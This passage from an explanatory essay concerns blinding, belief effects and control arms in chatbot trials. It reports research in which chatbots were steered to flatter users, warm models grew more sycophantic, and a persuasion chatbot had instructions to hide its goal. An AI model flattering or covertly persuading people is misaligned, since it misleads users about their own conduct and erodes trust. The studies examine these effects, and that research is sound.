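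Chance adds further uncertainty. At the end of the trial, 73 people in each arm answered a question about their attitude to AI. If the same people also guessed their arm, and all of them chose a version, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the arms in the share who said "generative" runs from about −15 to +15 percentage points. That is consistent with some unblinding, but not with nearly as much as in the MDMA trial, where the share who said "MDMA" differed by 74 points.

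Reporting participants' guesses in full would have taken one sentence. In *Enhancing the response inhibition skill of soccer players with repeated tDCS*, a trial of mild electrical brain stimulation, five of the 12 players who received stimulation guessed their arm correctly, four guessed wrongly and three were unsure. In the sham arm, four were right, five were wrong and three were unsure. Bang's index is 0.08 for stimulation and −0.08 for sham. However, 12 people per arm are too few to show that blinding worked, since the interval for the stimulation arm runs from −0.40 to 0.57.

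The Woebot result may also be weak evidence about chatbots that rely fully on a language model, because participants read little generated text. Campellone and colleagues reviewed all 2,207 replies the models had written for users, or about 27 per person. People in the language-model arm averaged 267 exchanges with the app, so the models apparently wrote about a tenth of the replies.

Participants communicated with the models through software that screened each message, withheld any that suggested a risk of harm, and steered users back if they strayed from the topic. The software also checked each reply for banned words and correct formatting before displaying it. The models belonged to the GPT-3 generation and were much weaker than current ones. A few odd replies still reached users. One user who wrote in Spanish received Spanish replies, and another, who had said only that they were hungover,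 was told that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories".

Many participants had little to compare Woebot with. Woebot Health reports that more than half had never used ChatGPT, and suggests that people could not yet tell generative from rules-based chatbots. ChatGPT was constantly in the news at the time, so participants may also have guessed "generative" for any chatbot that held a reasonable conversation. People who now use a language model every day might recognise a scripted chatbot much more easily.

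### Warmth and memory over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Everyone used the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B. The trial randomised how warm the chatbot was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether participants discussed personal matters or UK policy with it.

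The researchers set the warmth with a steering vector, not with written instructions. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and changing these numbers changes what it writes. Kirk and colleagues prepared thousands of pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. From these pairs they derived a list of numbers, the steering vector, that pushes the model from distant replies towards friendly ones. They then added a multiple of it at one stage of the model's processing:

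Steered state = original state + λ × steering vector

The trial used five settings of the multiplier λ: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At positive settings the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had its own experiences and showed an interest in the user. At negative settings it was formal and impersonal, and at 0 the vector had no effect.

Before the trial, 297 other people tested the dial. Each read three prepared conversations at different settings and had one live conversation. They rated each chatbot on scales such as "cold" to "warm" and "tool" to "friend", and also ranked replies to the same prompt side by side. Ratings of how relationship-seeking the chatbot seemed rose almost linearly with the setting. Replies were about equally coherent between −1 and 1, so Kirk and colleagues dropped the more extreme settings of −1.5 and 1.5. The test shows that people can perceive the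 differences when they meet several variants, but each person in the main trial met only one.

Participants might also try to change a chatbot's manner, and so no longer receive the version they were assigned. Kirk and colleagues simulated this with mid-conversation requests such as "act more like a tool". These requests shifted the style of models that followed written instructions by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than 0.25 points. The researchers tested settings of −1.5 and 1.5, so the milder settings in the trial may have been less stable. The unsteered model (setting 0) shifted as easily as the instructed ones, which is one reason the main analysis leaves out 0 and compares positive settings with negative ones.

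If a chatbot keeps the same tone when participants ask it to change, the treatment stays constant, but this does not blind participants. It may even give them a clue, because someone who asks for a friendlier tone and doesn't get it could suspect that the researchers have fixed the tone.

Participants noticed whether the chatbot had memory. In the memory arm, the chatbot received summaries of earlier conversations and instructions to use them. Once a week, participants rated whether it seemed to remember their previous conversations, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("definitely"). The average was 83.6 with memory and 33.0 without it. These averages do not show how many people were mistaken. An average of 33 could mean that nearly everyone was fairly sure the chatbot did not remember them, or that a third felt sure it did and the rest felt sure it did not.

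Warmth caused some of the mistakes. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a warm variant rated it 13.2 points more personalised than those with a cold one. If this figure comes from the same weekly question, as the methods suggest, warmth alone raised the rating about a quarter as much as real memory did. Perhaps participants felt that a chatbot that took such an interest in them must know them. If the arms of a trial differ in both memory and warmth, a question about memory will partly measure warmth.

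Participants noticed the memory, but they did not find the chatbot with memory more engaging, likeable or helpful, and after a month their emotional and social health was no better. They did see it as slightly more like a friend (by 3.0 points out of 100) and AI in general as slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points). This is encouraging for the hypothetical trial of a chatbot with memory, because it suggests that people can notice memory without giving higher ratings on every measure. The result might differ if a consent form told participants about both versions.

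It is unclear how much Kirk and colleagues' participants knew about the other arms. They gave informed consent and received educational material every week, and the researchers explained the study's aims after the last session. The article reports no question asking participants to guess which arm they were in.

There is some indirect evidence that participants with the less appealing variants did not feel cheated. About 91% of those who began the conversations reached the final session, and the drop-out rate did not differ between arms. In the MDMA trial, by contrast, more people dropped out of the placebo arm than the MDMA arm. The comparison is imperfect because Kirk and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, plus a bonus for each completed week, which gave even disappointed people a reason to stay.

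Across the month, participants with warm variants placed the chatbot 14.5 points closer to "friend" on the scale from tool to friend, and this difference was already present after the first week. Participants also found the warm variants more engaging, but that advantage fell from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Answers about the chatbot's character might therefore be much the same in the first and fourth weeks, while answers about how much people like it would change.

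People who used warm variants also reported more attachment. They were sadder when the week's conversations ended (by 6.0 points) and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future (by 5.8 points), though their emotional and social health did not improve. Participants rated themselves, so their beliefs about the chatbot may have contributed to the differences.

Kirk and colleagues also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot. 44% said goodbye, with no clear difference between the warm variants as a group and the cold ones. The questionnaires may therefore have exaggerated the effect of warmth, but the rate of goodbyes varied irregularly with warmth. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm chatbots and also fairly common with the coldest one, whose users were the most likely to feel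 worse about the chatbot afterwards.

### Flattery and perceived objectivity

Chatbot variants meant to differ only in warmth usually differ in other ways too. As Kirk and colleagues turned their dial from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's average score on tests of sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users or flatter them excessively) rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that models they trained to be warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on consequential tasks. Participants who like a warm chatbot may be responding partly to its agreement with them, whether or not they recognise it as flattery.

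*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on flattery with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either supported the writer or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. The chatbot had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

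After the live conversations, participants who had used the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

Stanford's summary of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), states that participants were equally likely to consider either kind of AI objective. According to the summary, this suggests that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. One reason may be that the models rarely told users outright that they were right. For example, when asked about a man who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a wish to understand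 the relationship.

The evidence that participants found the two AIs equally objective is weaker than the summary suggests. It appears to come from an analysis in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. After reading the replies or finishing the chat, participants wrote a few sentences about their impressions, and the researchers used a language model to check whether each comment described the AI as objective, fair or unbiased. This was true of 7% of comments on the approving AI and 8% of those on the disapproving one, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.18). More than 90% of comments did not mention objectivity, and Cheng and colleagues call the analysis limited.

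In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, all participants rated the adviser's objectivity. The article uses these ratings to show that flattery influenced people more when they considered the adviser objective, but it does not compare the average ratings for approving and disapproving replies. The research therefore provides no evidence that participants saw the flattering AI as less objective than the disapproving one, and only weak evidence that they saw the two as equally objective.

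In the live conversations, the disapproving chatbot was no more objective than the approving one, because the instructions for both fixed the verdict before the user typed anything. Similar ratings for the two would not show that people mistake flattery for balanced advice, since nobody in that experiment received balanced advice. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral arm partly because people often took neutral replies as approval.

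Participants must have noticed whether the chatbot took their side, since they came away with different views of their own behaviour. They probably did not realise why it did so. Someone told that she was right to leave her sister off the guest list could attribute the approval to her own conduct, when the chatbot's instructions would have led it to approve of almost anything. The researchers did not reveal the instructions until the end, when they told participants that the chatbot's stance had been part of the experiment.

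A participant could know that chatbots tend to flatter users and still believe that the one in the trial has understood her quarrel. Dan Jurafsky, the senior researcher on the project, told Stanford that users know that models flatter them but not that the flattery makes users more self-centred and dogmatic.

Tone is easier to notice but mattered much less. One of the experiments with imagined disputes also varied whether the reply was warm and chatty or neutral and machine-like, and this made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If researchers had matched the tone of the two arms and assumed that the remaining differences couldn't influence participants, they would have overlooked the difference that mattered most.

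### Detected, misattributed or missed

People can perceive a difference well on average and still misread individual chatbots. Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri found this in an October 2026 experiment, *A Cracked Mirror*. Each of 1,060 US adults had five three-minute chats with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Mistral Medium 3.5. Before each chat, hidden instructions assigned the model one of seven levels, from "very masculine" to "very feminine". Afterwards, participants rated how it had come across on the same scale.

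Average ratings followed the instructions but were closer to the middle of the scale, and ratings for neighbouring levels overlapped considerably. Participants rated models instructed to be neither masculine nor feminine as slightly masculine. The conversation topic, which was also randomly assigned, influenced the ratings too. When the instructions were masculine, chats about sport seemed more masculine than chats about relationships. One participant rated a "very feminine" chatbot as slightly masculine, citing its knowledge of mixed martial arts and saying it sounded "like my husband or brother".

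Fadaei and colleagues do not treat these ratings as right or wrong guesses, because there is no correct way to perform gender. Their participants also had more help than most trial participants, because they used up to five versions of the same model and knew what to look for after the first rating.

What people notice about a chatbot may depend on what they can compare it with. They can check its memory against what they told it yesterday. Long experience of friendly and unfriendly conversations helps them to recognise warmth, but the people who are warm towards them often know them well, which could be why participants credited warm chatbots with a memory the chatbots lacked. The Woebot participants needed to know how generated replies usually read in order to recognise a scripted one, and in 2023 many did not. Flattery may be the hardest to recognise, because people would need an independent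 view of their own behaviour, which is often what they were asking the chatbot for.

This explanation is a conjecture based on a few studies that asked different questions, but researchers could test it. If it is right, daily users of language models should be better than the Woebot participants at telling a generative chatbot from a scripted one. People who see an approving and a disapproving reply to the same story side by side should also recognise much more easily that the chatbot's verdict does not depend on the facts.

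Whether participants can correctly guess their arm from such perceptions also depends on what the other arms receive. In *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education*, a trial with 100 participants, only one arm had access to the chatbot, so the researchers could not blind anyone to having it. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* describes a trial with a control arm and two chatbot arms for people with chronic kidney disease. Patients knew whether they had a chatbot, but the researchers did not tell them which one, so asking them to guess their arm would be informative only for the comparison between the two chatbots.

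## How beliefs about a chatbot change the results

A participant who works out which arm she is in biases a trial only if her belief changes something the researchers measure. With a chatbot, that belief can also change the treatment, because a user who distrusts the chatbot may write different messages and so get different replies. Researchers can study these effects by varying what people believe while keeping the chatbot the same.

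### The balanced placebo design

In a balanced placebo design, researchers randomise what participants receive and, separately, what they are told about it. In a drug experiment, researchers tell half the participants that they are getting the drug and the other half that they are getting a placebo, but this is true for only some of each half. According to *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*, researchers have mostly used the design to study alcohol and caffeine in healthy volunteers, and they correct the false information afterwards.

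Suppose a team does this with a new language model and an older one that users cannot easily tell apart. The invented figures below are average improvements in mood, in points, after a month.

| | Told "new model" | Told "old model" |
|---|---|---|
| Received the new model | 13 | 7 |
| Received the old model | 8 | 4 |

In people who think they have the old model (the right-hand column), the new model adds 7 − 4 = 3 points of improvement. In people who have the old model (the bottom row), believing they have the new one adds 8 − 4 = 4 points. If the two effects simply added up, people who received the new model and knew it would improve by 4 + 3 + 4 = 11 points. They improve by 13, and statisticians call the extra two points an interaction. Perhaps people who believe they have the new model tell the chatbot more, and the new model makes better use of what they say than the old one would.

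An unblinded trial would compare 13 with 4 and show a benefit of nine points, three times the new model's benefit without the belief. Blinding would remove most of that exaggeration, but the interaction would remain a problem, because the new model adds three points for people who think they have the old one and five for people who think they have the new one. Placebo-controlled trials rest on the assumption that there is no such interaction. The review *How Instructions, Learning, and Expectations Shape Pain and Neurobiological Responses* explains that if there is one, these trials will over- or underestimate the drug's effect.

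The false descriptions have to be believable. Users won't accept that a chatbot has no memory if it asks about an interview they mentioned in an earlier conversation. Experimenters therefore vary descriptions of things users can't see, such as who wrote a reply, how good the model is or what data it can use.

*Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* proposes another way to isolate the effect of belief. Researchers tell all participants that they will get the drug and the placebo in turn, but give some of them the same one twice. In a chatbot trial, researchers could tell users that they will try two models, one of them new, but give some users the same model both times. If those users felt much better with the model they believed was new, their belief would be a likely reason, although they might instead have felt better by chance and then guessed that they were using the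 new model.

Most experiments with chatbots use only one row of the table. Everyone gets the same replies, and only the description of the chatbot differs. This measures the effect of belief directly, but it can't detect an interaction between belief and the replies.

### Expectations and task performance

Researchers tested fake AI on simple tasks before they turned to conversation. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants heard that an AI would analyse their webcam image and choose word puzzles to suit them, although nothing adapted to them. They rated their own performance higher than a control group rated theirs, but the two groups' error rates did not clearly differ. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) reported that people with a fake AI responded faster and performed better, even when the researchers had told them to expect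 it to perform poorly.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) used a more standard task, in which 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. The researchers gave them three descriptions of the mouse: it had no support, a predictive AI was correcting their movements, or an AI was adjusting the cursor using their heart rate and perspiration. The researchers also staged a small connection error and had the students rest a hand on a dummy sensor. None of the students suspected the deception, even when asked about it in the final interview.

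The task rests on Fitts' law, which relates the time a movement takes to the distance and size of the target:

Difficulty in bits = log₂(2 × distance / width)

Throughput is a measure that combines speed and accuracy. A target 16 cm away and 1 cm wide has a difficulty of log₂(32), or 5 bits, so someone who reaches it in 0.9 seconds has a throughput of about 5.6 bits per second.

| | No AI | "Predictive AI" | "Biosensor AI" |
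|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Throughput (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Errors | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Workload (0–100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |

The AI label raised expectations by about two points out of seven, but von Felten and colleagues found no reliable change in performance, workload or usability. One statistical test found a difference in usability, but a test better suited to the data did not. The biosensor version had the lowest usability score, so any effect of the AI label on usability would have been negative. In interviews, students nonetheless described the "predictive" mouse as smoother and faster. Researchers who relied on interviews might have concluded that the fake AI worked.

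There is good evidence that descriptions can raise expectations, but the size of the rise is less certain. The students answered the question immediately after hearing an impressive description of the mouse, so some may have repeated what the experimenter seemed to believe.

The findings on performance conflict. Pointing with a mouse is so well practised that belief may not improve it much, whereas the supposed AI in the 2023 experiment seemed to help people make decisions. A sample of 28 students is also large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. A chatbot trial that measures performance, for example by testing what people have learned, is probably less prone to belief effects than one that asks people how well they think they did, but researchers can't assume this.

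### Satisfaction

People who think they have an inferior model seem to like it less, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. Klesel and Messer (2026), in *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, offered 365 UK adults a choice between two versions of an invented chatbot, one rated five stars for performance and the other three. Both ran on GPT-4o mini. Almost everyone who saw only the stars chose the five-star version. Of the 173 people who also saw an energy label, which favoured the three-star version, 39% chose that version.

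Within that second group, people with the three-star version were less satisfied (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower (5.00 against 5.33). Their prompts were similar in number and length to those of the others, so there is no sign that they used the chatbot differently.

Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect. But the participants chose their own version, and those who chose one with two fewer stars to save energy may already have been more critical of AI than the others. If so, they would have given lower ratings whatever star rating they saw. The experiment would be much more convincing if it had randomly assigned the star rating each person saw.

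Trials of chatbot variants most need an experiment, still missing, on how results change when participants believe they have the better or worse version, because those who guess their arm usually come to believe one or the other. Researchers have put far more effort into studying beliefs about whether the replies come from a person or a machine.

### Feeling understood

People tend to find a reply less empathic when they think an AI wrote it. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described emotional situations from their own lives and received AI-written replies that differed only in whether they were labelled as written by a human or an AI. They rated the replies labelled as human as more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive and fewer negative emotions after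 reading them. The result held for different models, reply lengths and delays.

Some people who read a "human" reply suspected that AI had helped to write it, and they felt less supported. This result is harder to interpret because nobody was randomly assigned to suspect AI. Finding the reply cold may have led people to suspect AI, just as patients who don't improve may guess they are on placebo.

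Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, tested all four combinations of author and label in the balanced design. They took patients' questions from a medical forum, along with one answer from a physician and one from ChatGPT. Each participant imagined being the patient, read one answer under a true or false label, and rated its empathy from 1 to 5.

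| | Told "physician" | Told "chatbot" |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote the answer | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| A physician wrote the answer | 2.58 | 2.33 |

The real author made a difference of about one point and the label a difference of about 0.3, so the words mattered roughly three times as much as beliefs about who wrote them. There was no sign that either effect depended on the other. Ratings of quality, trust and liking followed the same pattern.

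The estimate of the label's effect has a weakness, however. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but analysed only the 1,454 who passed an attention check, summarised the question accurately and remembered who had supposedly written the answer. Of these, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. Unless the researchers deliberately assigned more people to the physician label, the exclusions removed many more people from the chatbot group, and the remaining groups may no longer be comparable.

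*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) supports these results in only the second of its two experiments. Participants rated advice to a friend facing a break-up, written by either people or GPT-4 and labelled as coming from a human or an AI. In the first experiment, which analysed 641 people, the label had no significant effect on any rating. Nearly a third of the original sample did not recall the label, so the researchers repeated it on every page in the second experiment. Among the 500 people analysed in that experiment, the human label raised ratings of overall quality from 3.60 to 3.91 and of emotional empathy from 3.08 to 3.41, on five-point scales. Its effects on two other kinds of empathy were not significant at the strict threshold the researchers had set.

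These differences are about as large as the one Rubin and colleagues found. Even in the first experiment, every average was slightly higher under the human label. The studies therefore disagree more about how much the label matters than about whether it does. The size of the effect may depend on the situation, since Rubin and colleagues' participants were waiting for a response to their own troubles, while Festor and colleagues' participants were judging advice meant for somebody else.

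One result from live conversations does not fit this explanation. Ebrahimi, Weisker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Assigned Label*, gave 187 people a single session with a mental health chatbot and told some of them it was human. They found that this description made no significant difference to perceived empathy, satisfaction or the impact of the session. However, they did not check whether people believed the description, so it may not have worked. People's willingness to accept AI beforehand predicted their ratings much better than the description did.

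The effect of the human label is fairly well established for single written replies but uncertain for conversations. It matters most in trials that compare a chatbot with a human helper. In a trial of two chatbot variants, participants normally all know they are talking to a machine, so the belief is the same in both arms.

### Attitudes

A label that says only "AI" seems to have little effect on how persuasive a message is. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The message raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The gain was 1.0 point smaller when the message was attributed to an AI instead of a human expert (95% confidence interval: 2.9 smaller to 0.8 larger). Of the people who saw a label,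 92% believed it, so the difference wasn't small because people ignored the label.

Two experiments with live debates had different results. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot weakened belief in conspiracy theories about equally whether people thought it was an AI or a person. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used an equivalent method for theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 when people knew they were debating an AI, and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants found the AI less neutral and more threatening. Ballot and colleagues had assumed the reverse, and so had expected a larger fall when people knew they were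 debating an AI.

Part of that gap may come from the analysis. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, about a third of that arm, but kept people in the AI arm who would have had the same doubts. Suppose that a third of the AI arm were equally suspicious and that the chatbot did not move them. The rest would then have shifted by 10 to 11 points, much closer to 13, so the exclusions could explain about half of the gap. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that their results conflict with the earlier study because health matters more to people personally and because the public has become warier of chatbots.

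Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do has a much clearer effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot was identical for everyone, and the server that ran it had no information about the arms. One arm saw no label, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and the third saw the same label along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which gave the position it would argue for, its method and an order to conceal its goal.

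Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the instructions. The AI label probably made no difference because even without it, 98–99% of people knew they had talked to a chatbot. People who had read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative, argued back more in their thoughts and rated the chatbot five points colder out of 100. The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure mattered, and the order to conceal the goal may have alarmed people more than the goal itself.

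A warning about bias also weakens persuasion. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most economists reject, such as the idea that rent control is beneficial. Without a warning, agreement fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when people had first read that the chatbot's training data favoured the opposing party and seen a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians.

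People who read this warning also wrote more and argued more in the conversation. Everyone used the same model with the same instructions, but the suspicious users had different conversations with it. Belief can therefore change the content of the treatment in a chatbot trial, whereas a capsule contains the same dose whatever the patient thinks of it.

#### Hidden sensing

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, came close to a balanced placebo design. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and held four conversations with a chatbot that argued against their opinions. In two, the headset passed their heart rate and pupil size to the chatbot, which had instructions to infer their state of mind and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations.

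Participants had two conversations, one with sensing and one without, before they knew about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had two more conversations, again one of each kind. In the later conversation without sensing, participants therefore believed the chatbot was using signals it did not receive. The table gives average ratings of how persuasive the chatbot was, on a scale from 1 to 7. The approximate values are derived from other averages in the paper.

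| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing on | 3.75 | about 2.2 |
| Sensing off | 2.33 | about 1.9 |

While the sensing was secret, it raised the rating by 1.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). After it was disclosed, the difference was 0.33 points (−0.11 to 0.78). People may have marked the chatbot down once they knew about its methods, but anything else that changed over the session could also explain the smaller difference, because the disclosure always came halfway through. The order couldn't be reversed, since nobody can return to being unaware. People may have been tired of arguing by the third conversation, or may have picked their most interesting topics first.

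Wei and colleagues looked for a gradual decline but instead found a sudden drop of about 1.6 points when participants were told about the sensing. This makes tiredness a less likely explanation, but other changes at the midpoint could also have caused the drop. Telling a random half of the participants about the sensing from the start would have separated the effect of awareness from the effect of time.

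Ratings fell by about 1.5 points for conversations with sensing but only about 0.5 points for those without it. If belief alone had lowered the ratings, one might expect both to have fallen equally. Perhaps people recognised and resented the adaptation once they knew to look for it, although one participant said they "couldn't really tell what it was doing" with the signals. The ratings without sensing were also already near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall.

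Actual changes of opinion followed a different pattern. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. There was no clear sign that the disclosure altered this, though a study of 24 participants could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result is a reason to measure opinions before and after a conversation, as well as asking people how persuasive they found it.

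Two large randomised experiments support the view that beliefs about a chatbot's purpose or loyalties can change how much it persuades people. Researchers disagree about whether it matters that people think they are debating a human, and few studies have tested the effect of knowing about hidden adaptation.

### Symptoms

None of these experiments followed people for long enough to measure a change in depression, anxiety or loneliness. The closest results concern feelings during or straight after a conversation, and they differ. Rubin and colleagues' participants felt better after a reply they thought was human. But *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people disclosed their feelings for 25 minutes and benefited emotionally whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI. These findings could both be right if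 putting troubles into words helps regardless of who is listening, while the supposed author affects how much comfort a particular reply gives.

When beliefs about a chatbot clearly changed empathy ratings or attitudes, the effects reported in standard deviations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3. That is about half the bias of 0.56 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found when unblinded patients, mostly in acupuncture trials, rated their own symptoms. The chatbot figures come from single sessions about policies, conspiracy theories or strangers' break-ups. The effect of belief might grow over a month of conversations about a person's own life, as it may over repeated meetings with an acupuncturist. It might also shrink as people learn what their chatbot can do.

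Researchers could test the effect of belief directly by giving everyone the same chatbot for a month, telling a random half that it has adapted to their personality, and comparing the two groups' mood at the end. Sandra and colleagues did much the same with a sham pain machine, and people who thought it was personalised reported more relief.

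## Choosing a control arm for a chatbot trial

The choice of control determines which explanations for a chatbot's apparent benefit researchers can rule out, such as hope, regular contact or having something to do. The table lists controls in order of similarity to the chatbot under test, starting with the least similar.

| Control arm | Example | What a difference between the arms may include |
|---|---|---|
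| Waiting list | A therapy chatbot against waiting | The replies, attention, novelty, hope, and disappointment at having to wait |
| Another kind of help | A chatbot for new mothers against monthly children's books | The chatbot's advantage over the books, and any difference in hopes |
| Same app without the language model | A diet coach with and without generated text | The generated text, and any extra contact that comes with it |
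| Same model on a neutral topic | Personal advice against talk about hobbies | The advice, and the effect of dwelling on a problem |
| Same model with another voice or task | ChatGPT by voice against ChatGPT by text | The voice or task, and any difference in time spent |

### Waiting lists

Therabot is a chatbot that uses a language model to deliver a form of cognitive behavioural therapy. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. All had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 of them had access to Therabot and received daily prompts to use it, while the other 104 were on a waiting list.

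The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a commentary on the trial, reports that scores on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27 fell by 6.13 points in the Therabot arm and 2.63 in the waiting-list arm after four weeks. After eight weeks the falls were 7.93 and 4.22 points. People on the waiting list thus improved more than half as much as those given Therabot, and without a control arm the apparent benefit would have been roughly twice as large.

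The 3.5-point difference between the arms at four weeks includes the effect of the daily prompts, as well as the effects of hope and disappointment, which a waiting list does not control for. People on a waiting list may also put off looking for other help because they expect to get some soon. Staff also contributed to the difference. They checked Therabot's replies after it sent them, and intervened 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies.

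The Therabot group improved more than the waiting-list group by about 0.58 standard deviations of individual change. That is close to the bias of 0.56 that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found, mostly in acupuncture trials. The waiting-list design cannot rule out that much of the benefit came from knowing who had the treatment, though this doesn't show that Therabot is ineffective. The Mental Elf notes that about 27% of participants were already receiving other treatment.

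With a waiting list, the choice of question can even create a difference between the groups. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, Tong, Wong and colleagues (2025) gave 140 adults in Hong Kong ten scripted chatbot sessions over ten days while another 145 waited. One main outcome was how likely participants thought they were to use "the web-based mental well-being intervention" in the coming week. The waiting group could not use the chatbots until the study ended, so they had good reason to give a low answer.

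The chatbot group also had milder depressive symptoms after the ten days, by 0.26 standard deviations, but the groups no longer differed significantly at the last follow-up. Participants filled in the questionnaires themselves and knew whether they were on the waiting list, although Tong and colleagues call their trial "assessor-blinded".

### Books instead of a chatbot

Researchers can reduce disappointment among control participants by giving them something of their own. *Generative AI Chatbot Shows No Postpartum Mental Health Benefit* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a US trial that did this with a book club. The trial, published in *JAMA Network Open* in late 2026, had 400 participants from racial and ethnic minority groups who were pregnant or had a baby under six months old. Half could ask questions of Rosie, a chatbot about maternal health. The other half received a children's book every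 month and could contact the study's staff.

After a year, the two arms had almost the same anxiety and depression scores. The depression score was 0.23 points better in the Rosie arm (95% confidence interval from 1.05 points better to 0.59 worse), on the same 27-point questionnaire as in the Therabot trial.

The Therabot and Rosie trials can't show that chatbots beat waiting lists but fail against proper controls, because they differed in more than their control arms. Therabot's users had marked symptoms, while most of Rosie's did not. The median depression score at the start of the Rosie trial was 3, so half of the participants could not have improved by more than three points whatever they received. The trials also differed in length, and Rosie answers health questions whereas Therabot offers therapy.

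The books may also have done some good. A parent who reads to a baby every evening may enjoy it and feel closer to the child, and the optional contact with staff could have helped some people. Gallagher reports that the researchers thought their control might have narrowed the difference between the groups. The team also used a book club in a smaller trial with Spanish-speaking mothers. Norell, Marin Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) raise the same possibility for that trial in *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*.

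A book is also a poor control for what a health chatbot teaches people to notice. Among participants who were pregnant at the start, those with Rosie reported 40% more pregnancy complications after a year than those in the control arm (95% confidence interval 2% to 92%). The researchers suggest that chance, an imbalance between the arms or greater awareness of symptoms could explain this. If awareness is the reason, Rosie changed what women reported without changing their health. A leaflet teaching the same facts would have controlled for awareness better, but it would have left less for the chatbot to add.

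Mothers in both arms could still search the web or use a public chatbot, so the trial estimates what Rosie adds to those sources. That is the right comparison for a clinic deciding whether to recommend Rosie, but a poor test of whether chatbots can help at all. Almost everyone with Rosie asked at least one question, but the researchers paid them 50 cents for each one, up to $45, so the figures on use are also hard to apply to a clinic.

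### The same app without the language model

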